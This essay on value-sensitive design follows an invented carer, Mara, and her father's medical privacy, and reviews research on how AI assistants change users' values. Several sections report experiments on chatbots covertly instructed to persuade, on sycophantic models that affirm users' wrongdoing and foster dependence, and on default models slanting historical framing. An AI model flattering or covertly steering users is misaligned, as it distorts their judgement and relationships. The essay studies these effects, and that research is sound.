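Sometimes the conflict is between stakeholders rather than values. Nearly every user might want the assistant to remember medical details, while the people those details describe strongly object. VSD handles such cases with a method called value dams and flows. A flow is a feature that most stakeholders want, which the team should usually include. A dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, which the team should avoid. The father's objection would count as a dam, even though users would outvote him. With enough stakeholders, though, almost every feature has a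 determined opponent.

Stakeholders can also negotiate, but van de Poel warns that the result may merely reflect who has the most power. He has more hope for deliberation that leads to what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same arrangement for different reasons. The father might support the rule on stored profiles to protect his dignity, and the company's lawyers might support it to avoid a lawsuit.

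If deliberation fails, someone has to choose, and Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that VSD provides no normative basis for the choice. Alan Borning and Michael Muller made a seemingly opposite complaint, that VSD assumes universal values too readily. Van de Poel answers that designers work amid moral disagreement and uncertainty, so VSD should not be tied to one moral theory. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) partly supports him. It reports that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, and recommends drawing on several. Using several theories helps a team notice more values, but it does not settle whether the father or the brother should prevail.

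Van de Poel notes that some people think it important to treat other races differently, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He therefore wants designers to aim at what people have reason to value, and to use joint moral deliberation to examine what stakeholders tell them. This improves on the older definition of a value as whatever people consider important. If Mara felt at ease in December about pasting in her father's letters, that would not by itself show that his privacy had become less important. But the participants still have to decide which reasons are good ones, and some of them may have used an assistant for years, which could have influenced their judgment.

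### Compared with ratings and a constitution

The same privacy question looks different when a developer relies on preference ratings or on a written set of principles, often called a constitution.

| | Preference ratings | Constitution | VSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Paid raters and users | Mostly the developer's staff and advisers | Users, designers and people affected by the system who do not use it |
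| What the developer records | Which answer someone preferred | General principles, sometimes with reasons | Values, what people mean by them, and the requirements that follow |
| How conflicts end | Training combines the ratings into one score. | The authors rank the principles or leave the balance to the model. | People deliberate, or the team redesigns the product. |
| The father's privacy | It counts if a rater happens to think of it. | It depends on how the model applies a general principle to him. | Researchers ask him, and his answer can become a requirement. |

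Raters often receive little guidance on what the values mean. Researchers at Anthropic said in 2022 that they had mostly let their paid raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues quote this remark in *Editorial Alignment* (2026) and call the result a kind of "aggregated intuition".

The research literature is not much more explicit. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. The measurements are somewhat rough. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated them as static, so the reported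 figure of 53% for papers that treated values as static is not much use.

Whether alignment needs a definition of value depends on the goal. Researchers at OpenAI, whom Smart and colleagues quote, assumed that they could align a superhuman model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the philosophy of human values. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop a model from causing mass deaths, which almost everyone opposes. Raters of the father's medical letters do need a definition, because one who thinks of privacy as secrecy and one who thinks of it as control would mark different answers as better.

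A careful VSD interview study costs more per person than collecting millions of ratings, and it can miss situations that a general principle would cover. There is also little evidence that VSD works. Van de Poel finds few good examples in which a team applied such an approach to several values from start to finish and someone systematically evaluated the result. He adds that researchers have concentrated on the early stages, such as collecting values, and neglected the harder work of realising them in a product.

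A developer can combine methods. For example, it could interview people who receive care, use their answers to word a principle about relatives' health, and then ask some of them to rate how well the model follows it.

### Adapting the method to AI

*A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (Umbrello and De Bellis, 2018) proposes VSD for machines that gather information, decide and act. Umbrello and De Bellis argue that holding whoever caused a harm responsible starts too late and discourages inventors from taking risks. They also find users' informed consent inadequate, because users may not understand a new technology and a company can pay them to drop their objections. VSD starts earlier and continues throughout the design process. For example, the designers of a self-driving car might begin by equating safety with strict obedience to traffic rules, then learn from road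 trials that the car is safer if it drives more like a person. They would then change how they specify safety while still holding it as a value. Umbrello and De Bellis argue that VSD is worth trying, and allow that another method may turn out to be better.

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) addresses two further problems that learning systems cause. People may not understand how a system learned something, so designers have to give particular attention to transparency, explicability and accountability. A system that keeps learning may also lose the values its designers built into it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore extend VSD to the system's whole life, with monitoring and redesign after release.

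In several studies published in 2026, researchers asked people about their values in connection with language models. Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot. At a first workshop in late 2025, four senior editors agreed that the chatbot's answers should draw on reliable articles and suit younger readers, but nobody could turn this into instructions for a model. For a second workshop, in spring 2026, four editors each corrected three of the prototype's answers to real users. The group then discussed the corrections and compiled a list of values and rules.

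The researchers then produced answers in styles they expected the editors to dislike, including a social media style with emojis. The editors had to justify every correction with an item on the list or change the list. They finished with five values, such as "Do not talk down to the reader", and twelve rules, such as avoiding assumptions about the reader. The developers replaced the chatbot's conversational style with impersonal answers that open with a summary.

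Seeing unsuitable answers helped the editors state rules about tone that they had not managed to state before. A privacy researcher could borrow this technique. Mara's father might struggle to define privacy, but if he read a draft telling a neighbour about his diagnosis, he could probably explain what was wrong with it. Enni and colleagues acknowledge that the editors could influence the project but that management owned it and could override them. The encyclopedia's readers took no part.

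*Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies an activity in which efficiency is rarely the goal. Eight young Korean Christians kept a diary of their prayers for two weeks. The researchers identified four values from the diaries and interviews: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity, by which participants meant sincerity and a genuine connection with God. The researchers then designed four imaginary AI services and showed storyboards of them to 21 Korean Christians.

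One service, Daily Thankful, would search a person's messages, posts and other digital traces for things to be grateful for. Fourteen of the 21 participants were willing to use it, more than for any other service. But it also drew some of the strongest objections, because many participants thought the purpose of such a prayer was to look back over the day oneself. A developer who only counted how many people would use each service would have built Daily Thankful without learning that it might replace this reflection. Since the participants only imagined using the services, the study cannot show whether their objections would have lasted through a month of use.

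Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate choice. A values hierarchy can therefore end in a requirement that the system not be involved in a particular activity. One diary participant asked ChatGPT for help with a prayer and disliked receiving a finished text, but he appreciated a Bible application that asked him questions. If anyone had asked Mara in her first month, she might have made a similar distinction.

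In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) gathered people's values while they were using AI. Twelve researchers from different disciplines kept a diary of moments when a language model's answer did not fit their situation. One had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. In workshops lasting about three hours, the participants discussed why these moments mattered and which values were at risk, then sketched ways to intervene. Their ideas included a world map showing where an answer's content comes from, sliders for competing values and a daily limit on use.

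Arzberger and colleagues describe four roles that such tools could support: adjusting the model, understanding its perspective, deciding when not to use it, and building shared norms with other users. Several of the proposals remained abstract, and the study did not test them in a working system. The approach lets people express a value when they discover it, even long after release. But three of the four roles are open only to someone who uses the system. Mara's father, who never sees the assistant, cannot adjust it or protect his medical letters by declining to use it.

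### Five ways a value can change after release

VSD usually fixes the relevant values during design, before anyone has used the product. In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel noted that writers on VSD had paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a system. He proposed a taxonomy of value changes and some technical features to allow for them. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the taxonomy with the engineering examples below. The examples for the assistant are invented.

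| What changes | Engineering example | Possible example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges. | Sustainability became a goal in the design of energy technology. | People begin to prize messages written without AI. |
| An existing value becomes relevant to the technology. | Noise from wind turbines turned out to affect neighbours' health. | Doctors learn that carers use old drafts as a medical history, so completeness starts to matter. |
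| Priorities change. | Car designers gave more weight to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. | Users rank convenience above a relative's privacy. |
| The meaning of a value changes. | People came to understand privacy more in terms of data than of physical space. | "Candid" comes to mean "accurate". |
| The specification changes. | The European Union outlawed battery cages, although animal welfare was not a new concern. | A regulator requires a relative's consent before an assistant stores health details. |

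The categories need different fixes. A new specification may need only a new rule, but when a value's meaning changes, the model can keep following an old rule that no longer serves its purpose.

Some of these changes are improvements. Neighbours' health became relevant to wind turbines because people learned something new. Experience can also teach people what a value involves. People whose companions wore Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording. A diary participant in the prayer study recalled that remote worship had counted as heresy before the pandemic. If a developer designed a product to follow only the values its users held at release, the product could not reflect this kind of learning.

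### Designing an assistant that can be corrected

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend anticipating change better, considering values throughout a product's life, and designing for adaptability, flexibility in use and value robustness. *Value Change Sensitive Design*, a chapter on extending VSD to implementation and maintenance, likewise treats every part of a project as open to change. This takes time, which AI companies are reluctant to spend. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel calls it "a worrying development" that firms racing to release generative AI hardly stop to consider values.

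A product is adaptable if people can alter its parts or settings after release. How easily a developer can change a value in a language model depends on where the developer put it. Retraining can change the model's general behaviour but may have side effects. Editing a principle is quick if the model reads it each time it answers, but a developer that used the principle only in training has to retrain the model. A team that expects ideas about privacy to change should therefore keep its rule on relatives' health details in an editable instruction or filter, with a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

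Protections that are easy to edit are also easy to weaken. If users complain that the assistant keeps forgetting their relatives' illnesses, the company could remove the father's protection in an afternoon. Enni and colleagues suggest treating the encyclopedia's editorial standard as a constitution that nobody could override without a formal editorial process. The assistant's developer could similarly require the consent of a panel that includes people who receive care to override the father's protection.

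Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend their design features particularly for value changes with an external cause. If a regulator changes the law on health data, the developer should adapt. But if Mara cares less about her father's privacy because her assistant accepted his letters for a year without comment, a developer that adapts to her new view repeats the mistake made in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Even with an adaptable design, the developer still has to find out what caused a change in values.

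Flexibility in use means that people can use a product in different ways without altering it. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that people can adjust by hand when their views on energy change. An assistant is already flexible in this sense, as Mara showed when she used hers as a diary, but it often lacks defaults that are easy to reverse. The developer could let stored notes expire after six months unless the user renews them, so that the assistant does not keep the note that Mara "dislikes conflict" for years. The developer could also keep earlier versions of its principles and models, so it can return to them if a change turns out badly.

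Once the brother knows about the incontinence, reversing the software's default cannot make him forget it. The father also has no access to the settings. The default for information about other people should therefore be the cautious option, because a user can always disclose more later.

The third feature, value robustness, means that a design remains good enough even if people come to rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values and choosing the design with the best average score across them. The invented scores below, out of ten, compare three ways of handling the father's letters.

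| Design | Privacy as secrecy | Privacy as control | Privacy as contextual integrity | Mara's December values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the details for later conversations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Refuse all medical letters | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Use the letter once, then delete it unless the father agrees | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |

A developer that optimised for Mara's December values would keep everything. The third design ranks first under only two of the four sets of values, but it scores at least 6 under all four and has the highest average.

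The average depends on which sets of values the team lists. If the team added four more users with Mara's December values, keeping everything would win by 6.5 to 6.4. A developer that recruits only from its own users could easily end up with such a list. A good average can also include a very low score. The team could guard against both problems by requiring every option to score at least 5 out of 10 under each set of values. Keeping everything would then fail however many satisfied users the team added, as long as the list included the father's view.

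## Detecting value change once people use the system

The developer's ability to correct a design only helps if someone notices that it needs correcting. In Mara's case, the people best placed to notice have changed along with her. She approves of her messages, her brother has got used to them, and the product team has watched its ratings rise. Kudina and Verbeek describe this problem in their moral version of Collingridge's dilemma. Evaluators cannot know early on how a technology will change people's standards, and by the time they can, they may have adopted the new standards themselves.

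In Collingridge's original dilemma, people can still regret what happened. Residents of a town rebuilt around the car can complain about the noise and danger, even if they can do little about them. In the moral version, residents may have stopped thinking of streets as places where children play, and so see nothing to complain about.

### Imagining the change, containing it or watching it

Around 2009, the philosophers Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink developed the technomoral scenario as a way to imagine moral change before it happens. Unlike in the value scenarios of VSD, the characters' values change along with the technology. Scenario writers first describe current moral views and practices in the area the technology will enter. They then work out what people would argue about, using patterns that recur in debates about new technology, such as the claim that the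 invention is only more of the same. Finally, they judge how the argument would plausibly end and use that outcome as the starting point for another round.

A scenario for Mara's assistant might begin with the expectation that a daughter writes her own messages. Her brother discovers that the assistant wrote her updates, and the family quarrels. Over time, people come to accept machine-written drafts as long as the facts are true. Later, a clumsy message full of feeling starts to seem inconsiderate, because the sender could easily have tidied it up.

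A team can write such a scenario before building anything. But each round depends on guesses from the previous one, and Kudina and Verbeek consider the results too speculative to rely on. The same starting point could equally lead to families who value clumsy messages because a machine would not have written them.

Van de Poel suggests treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society. In 2016 he listed 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, including monitoring the effects, expanding gradually, being able to stop, informing the people involved and giving extra protection to vulnerable people. A developer could release Mara's agent to 500 families before offering it to everyone, and withdraw it if it sent private details to the wrong people.

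This limits the damage, but some families are still harmed. Kudina and Verbeek also object that the experimenters give up on anticipating what will happen. And the experiment can change the standards used to decide whether it continues. After six months, the families may no longer regard a disclosed diagnosis as a serious breach. The organisers could fix the stopping rules at the start, but then they would have to ignore anything the families learned during the experiment.

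Kudina and Verbeek prefer to study mediation as it happens, while a technology is reaching its first users and people are still trying to say what is strange about it. This requires a real product, which will already have had some influence on its users, and the analyst learns only about the near future. The time for study may also be short, because a developer can update an assistant for every user on the same day, although many new features still start with a small group.

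### What people meant by privacy when Google Glass appeared

For *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera. In 2013 Google began selling Glass for $1,500 to selected early users it called Explorers, so for a while far more people had opinions about it than had worn it.

They examined what people found welcome, odd or threatening about Glass and asked what idea of privacy was taking shape in these reactions, rather than starting with a definition of privacy and counting violations of it. They call this the study of "morality in the making".

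Part of the discussion was about privacy in the familiar sense of control over personal information, such as what Glass would record and who would get the recordings. People also talked about privacy in public places, where they had always accepted that strangers could see them, but not that a stranger who seemed only to be looking might be filming. Others replied that phones and security cameras had long ago ended that kind of privacy. People were also uneasy about talking to someone with a camera at eye level, even when it was switched off. Privacy here concerned how two people are present to each other, so deleting a recording would not restore it.

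These meanings call for different designs. A light that shows when the camera is recording would help the person in the street, but it would do much less for the friend across the table, who dislikes having a camera pointed at her at all.

The study cannot show how common each meaning was, because people who comment online are not a representative sample. Kudina and Verbeek also had no record of what the same people had meant by privacy before they heard of Glass. Some may already have held the wider idea and only now had a reason to express it. Google ended consumer sales in January 2015, so nobody learned whether people would have become used to the camera. Kudina and Verbeek claim only a modest kind of anticipation, and the study supports that claim. They could tell a designer which concerns were forming, but not which would last.

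### Where to look for a change

An analyst who waits for public comments will miss changes that nobody finds worth discussing. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra provide a more systematic list of places to look. They argue that technology affects moral beliefs and practices through six mechanisms in three domains: how people decide, relate to one another and perceive situations. The examples in the right-hand column apply these mechanisms to Mara.

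| Domain | Mechanism | What an analyst might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The technology adds options. | Mara can now send a full update after a bad visit without speaking to anyone. |
| Decisions | It changes the cost of deciding. | A calm message takes a minute and a phone call takes an evening. |
| Relationships | It makes new relationships possible. | She confides in the assistant. |
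| Relationships | It changes burdens and expectations. | Her siblings start to expect an update every week. |
| Relationships | It changes the balance of power. | She controls the family's picture of her father, and he cannot see it. |
| Perception | It changes information, mental models and metaphors. | She begins to describe her visits in terms of "boundaries". |

Danaher and Sætra add that the mechanisms interact and have further effects. For example, once drafts make updates easier to write, Mara's siblings expect more updates, and she then needs the drafts to keep up. The taxonomy does not show how large any effect is, but a team can use each row to choose something to measure.

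*Values that Matter*, a method by Merlijn Smits, Verbeek and colleagues, combines VSD with mediation theory to bring this kind of inquiry into design. The team identifies the values at stake, asks how the technology would affect what those values mean to people, and returns to that question as the design develops. For a sensor that continuously monitors hospital patients, the team would ask whether it makes patients safer. The team would also ask whether nurses and patients come to understand safety as a normal reading on a screen, and whether nurses then stop going to look at patients who seem unwell but have normal readings.

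The method makes a team treat values as something its product can change. The team must still judge which shifts in meaning are real, and a small trial on one ward cannot separate the sensor's influence from that of a new head nurse. To establish causes, the team would need to compare people who used the technology with similar people who did not.

### Systems instructed to change minds

In most experiments on AI and attitudes, researchers instructed the system to take a side. These experiments provide good evidence of how such a system can affect people, but weaker evidence of how an ordinary assistant affects them.

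In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an assistant configured to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

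Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, later ran two more experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them, drawing partly on an interview with Williams-Ceci. In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group received suggestions of about 24 words that always favoured testing, and could accept them with the tab key. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and a control group wrote unaided.

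On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group did. The suggestions also had more effect than the list of arguments did. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested text, and the shift appeared among them too.

The second experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researchers had measured the participants' opinions weeks earlier. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the bias, while the control group's opinions did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Most participants thought the AI was balanced and denied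 that it had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological mechanism. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just written, infer their attitudes from it, or just have the suggested arguments fresh in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people take up suggestions from moment to moment, reports that people stop generating ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating the ideas the AI presents, which could contribute to the change in attitudes. If Mara types her four angry lines before she sees a draft, she has at least remembered the visit for herself, whereas if she only asks for "the usual update", the draft may determine what she remembers.

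Both experiments concerned opinions about policy, and the researchers measured only short-term effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgement and measured it again two weeks later. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of about 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

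The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the 47 people who returned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the control condition hardly changed.

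The experiment supports the claim that the shift lasted two weeks, but not that it grew. Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened over that time, because the standardised effect sizes were larger at the follow-up. However, the follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from the ones participants gave straight after the conversation.

Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, because some were extreme by chance (regression to the mean). The control ratings averaged about 5.5, so high ones could have drifted down and low ones up without changing the average. Teng and colleagues report that supplementary analyses ruled out this explanation. A future experiment could avoid the problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random. Because participants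 found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them.

Another experiment found almost no effect. Jiang, Guo and colleagues presented it in *Beyond One-Way Influence* at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics. Two groups spent at least ten minutes debating a chatbot, GPT-4o, that took the opposite side. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal information about the participant. The third group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

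On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the reading group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. The differences were not statistically significant. The chatbots' positions shifted more, by 1.2 and 1.5 points, mostly towards the view of the person they were meant to argue with.

The reading group had also met an opposing argument, so this result compares a chat with a text and doesn't show that talking to an AI leaves opinions unchanged. Jiang and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so someone who reacted against the chatbot counted the same as someone it had persuaded. The groups were also small, with 83, 84 and 82 people after exclusions. By a standard calculation, a study with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which here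 is about half a point, so a smaller influence would usually go undetected.

Still, the contrast with the autocomplete experiments makes sense, because a person who debates an opponent knows that someone is trying to change her mind and can prepare a reply, while a person who accepts a suggested end to her sentence has the impression of expressing her own view. Mara's assistant resembles autocomplete in this respect. Jiang and colleagues' chatbots suggest the additional risk that a system that gives way to its user will repeat her own view back to her in better prose.

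### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

For alignment, it matters more how an assistant affects people when nobody has asked it to argue for anything. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) come closest to a clean test of this. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two historical events from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The events were the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some of the AI summaries had a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. For the default ones, the researchers only told the model to act as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate.

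Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those who read the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The average reader of the default summaries was more liberal than about 56% of those who read Wikipedia. The deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect.

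A tenth of a point is a small change for one reader, but it would matter if millions of people got their history from the same model. The finding is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. They tested only two events and one model, and measured opinions once, right after the reading. Further checks showed that GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to many similar events, but did not show that readers' opinions followed. Wikipedia was a comparison text rather than a neutral standard, so the experiment cannot show which text moved people away from the view they would otherwise have held.

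Research on sycophancy concerns situations more like Mara's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in the journal Science) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail two experiments with 1,604 participants.

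In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which human readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either approved of their behaviour or did not. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

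After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. This may be partly because the chatbot mentioned the other person less often. Yet people who used it rated its answers 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

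This experiment falls between the two kinds, because the researchers wrote the approving chatbot's instructions but checked that it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. They compared it with a disapproving chatbot rather than a neutral baseline. Without a group that talked to nobody, or a measure of people's views beforehand, it is impossible to tell how much of the one-point gap comes from approval making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them less so. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the chat, and people who intend to apologise do not always do it.

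Suppose Mara describes the visit when she shouted at her father. The experiment gives some reason to expect that an approving reply would leave her surer of herself and less inclined to make up with him than a critical one would. The approving reply would also leave her more satisfied, and she might give it a thumbs-up.

The effect may extend to people outside the conversation. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues use the term "norm leakage" for the possible carry-over of habits from AI chats into dealings with people. The best evidence they review comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people, all of whom worked with the same model. Those who believed it was an AI made more demands than those who believed it was a person, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work 0.24 standard deviations more harshly. Gu and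 colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence is short-term, and that a four-week study linking heavy AI use with less socialising could not establish the cause because it had no group without AI.

### Looking for value change in 1.5 million conversations

Mara uses her assistant for a year, far longer than the minutes a laboratory study lasts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, studied real use by having Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not match those values. They rated the potential for each kind of harm from none to severe, and separately looked for signs that the harm had occurred.

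Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In the cases that concerned value judgements, people nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely disputed the answer.

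One pattern closely resembles Mara's use of drafts. People asked for complete messages to partners and relatives and appeared to send them unchanged. Some came back with regrets, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations (about 270 of the 1.5 million), and signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%.

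Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a distorted value judgement had demonstrably taken hold. They warn against reading this as good news, because they could recognise such a case only if the person expressed regret in the same conversation. People may regret something later without telling the assistant, or never notice that their judgement was distorted.

A more basic difficulty is that people feel regret only when they still hold the values they acted against. Someone whose values have changed has nothing to regret, so the most complete changes are the hardest to detect with this method. Mara would not be counted, because she says that the assistant has made her a better sister. A mediation theorist would also ask what her authentic values are, given that every tool she has used helped to form them. Sharma and colleagues reply in part that they measured potential, which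 requires evidence that a person is handing over her judgement but no knowledge of her true values.

They also looked at conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The proportion of such conversations rose during the year, though a change in who gives feedback could explain that. The higher ratings are more directly relevant to alignment, because a developer that trains on them rewards the conversations in which people are most likely to have given up their own judgement.

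### When the words on the scale change

All the experiments rely on a point on the scale meaning the same thing before and after. Psychologists who study organisations have known since the 1970s that it may not. Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change. In alpha change, people move along a stable scale. In beta change, they stretch or shrink the scale, so that a former 7 is now a 6. In gamma change, their understanding of what they are rating changes.

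Teng and colleagues' results could reflect both kinds of change. A student who lowers her immorality rating for the manager who promotes a relative may have become more tolerant of favouritism, or she may have thought about worse acts during the conversation and now reserve the high numbers for those. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoer did not change significantly, which would fit the second explanation. Teng and colleagues offer another explanation, that they had instructed the chatbot to target immorality and not punishment. Asking some participants to explain their new ratings would have helped to show whether their values or their use of the scale had changed.

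Kudina and Verbeek could notice changes that a fixed questionnaire would have missed, such as people starting to think of privacy in terms of cameras in a conversation. But they could not say how many people had changed or whether Glass was the cause. Random assignment and a control group are meant to answer those questions. The two kinds of study can therefore complement each other if they follow the same people. If one group shows a new meaning and a different group shows a stable score, a researcher cannot tell whether the two findings are related.

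Anchoring vignettes, a technique from political science, link them. To compare surveys across countries, Gary King and colleagues asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of invented people and to answer questions about themselves. If two respondents rate the same invented person differently, they are using the scale differently. The vignettes can also compare one person with herself a year earlier. For Mara, the vignette would be a message that is accurate but leaves out a quarrel.

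### A monitoring plan for Mara's assistant

The developer has to measure people's values before they start using a feature, because no one can measure in December what Mara valued in January. It may be too late to do this for most users of an established product, but the developer can still do it for each new feature. Suppose the developer is about to release a tool that drafts family updates and wants to know how a year of using it affects people's idea of candour.

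The study recruits people who care for a relative and randomly assigns their families to three groups. One group gets the tool as designed, with a finished draft. Another gets a version that first prompts them to say what the recipient ought to know. The third joins a waiting list and gets the tool after a year. The study assigns whole families so that siblings who might influence each other are in the same group. In all three groups, parents' health will decline, carers will tire and friends will give advice, so these other causes of value change should roughly balance out.

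The effect may be as small as the one Shu and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between two groups, the developer needs about 800 families in each group at the end of the study. If a third drop out, it has to recruit 1,200 per group, or 3,600 across the three groups. Some people on the waiting list will use another company's assistant. The developer should record this but keep them in their original group, because people who look for a substitute probably differ from those who don't.

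Before the tool arrives, and again after three, six and twelve months, carers rate how important it is to be candid with the family. Each time, they also read the same six invented messages, mixed with others that change, and say whether each is candid. One of the six accurately reports the parent's medication and next appointment but omits that the parent accused the writer of theft. The carers then write a short answer about what a brother abroad has a right to know. Repeated questioning could itself make carers think harder about candour, so the developer should question some of them only at the beginning and the end.

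With the carers' permission, the developer also measures how many of the conflicts in their rough notes appear in the messages they send. People on the waiting list can keep the same kind of notes. The results are more informative together than any one of them is alone.

| Importance of candour | Judgement of the message without the quarrel | Messages actually sent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
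| Falls | Unchanged | Omit more | People care less about candour than before. |
| Unchanged | More people call it candid | Omit more | The meaning of candour has narrowed. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Omit more | People accept the drafts without having changed their values. |
| Unchanged | More people call it candid | Unchanged | The idea has changed before the behaviour, or people are answering the survey less carefully. |

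A pattern is evidence about the tool only if it is stronger in the first group than in the waiting-list group. If it is also stronger than in the second group, the cause is probably the finished draft rather than AI use in general.

To check these explanations, interviewers follow 36 families, 12 from each group. They speak to each carer at the start, middle and end about messages the carer actually sent, and to a brother or sister who received them. At the last interview, they show Mara what she wrote in January about her brother's right to know and ask whether she still agrees. They show her the answer in her own words because people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Two analysts then separately read the interviews, with dates and mentions of the tool removed, and note what each person means by candour. If they cannot tell the January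 interviews from the December ones, the change in meaning may be an artefact of the survey.

Mara's father belongs in the study too. An interviewer could read him two invented updates and ask which he would want his son to receive. His illness will affect his answers as the year goes on, so the early ones matter most.

The assistant will probably change during the year. If the developer retrains the model in May, the December results will reflect both versions. The developer can keep a fixed version for some of the families, or at least log every change to the model, the system prompt and the interface so that analysts can look for a break at those dates. Because the company has an interest in finding no shift, outside researchers should hold the data and publish the analysis plan in advance. The plan should specify how large a shift must be for the developer to stop training on ratings of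 family messages until people have reviewed them. Deciding whether such a shift is for the worse requires a separate judgement.

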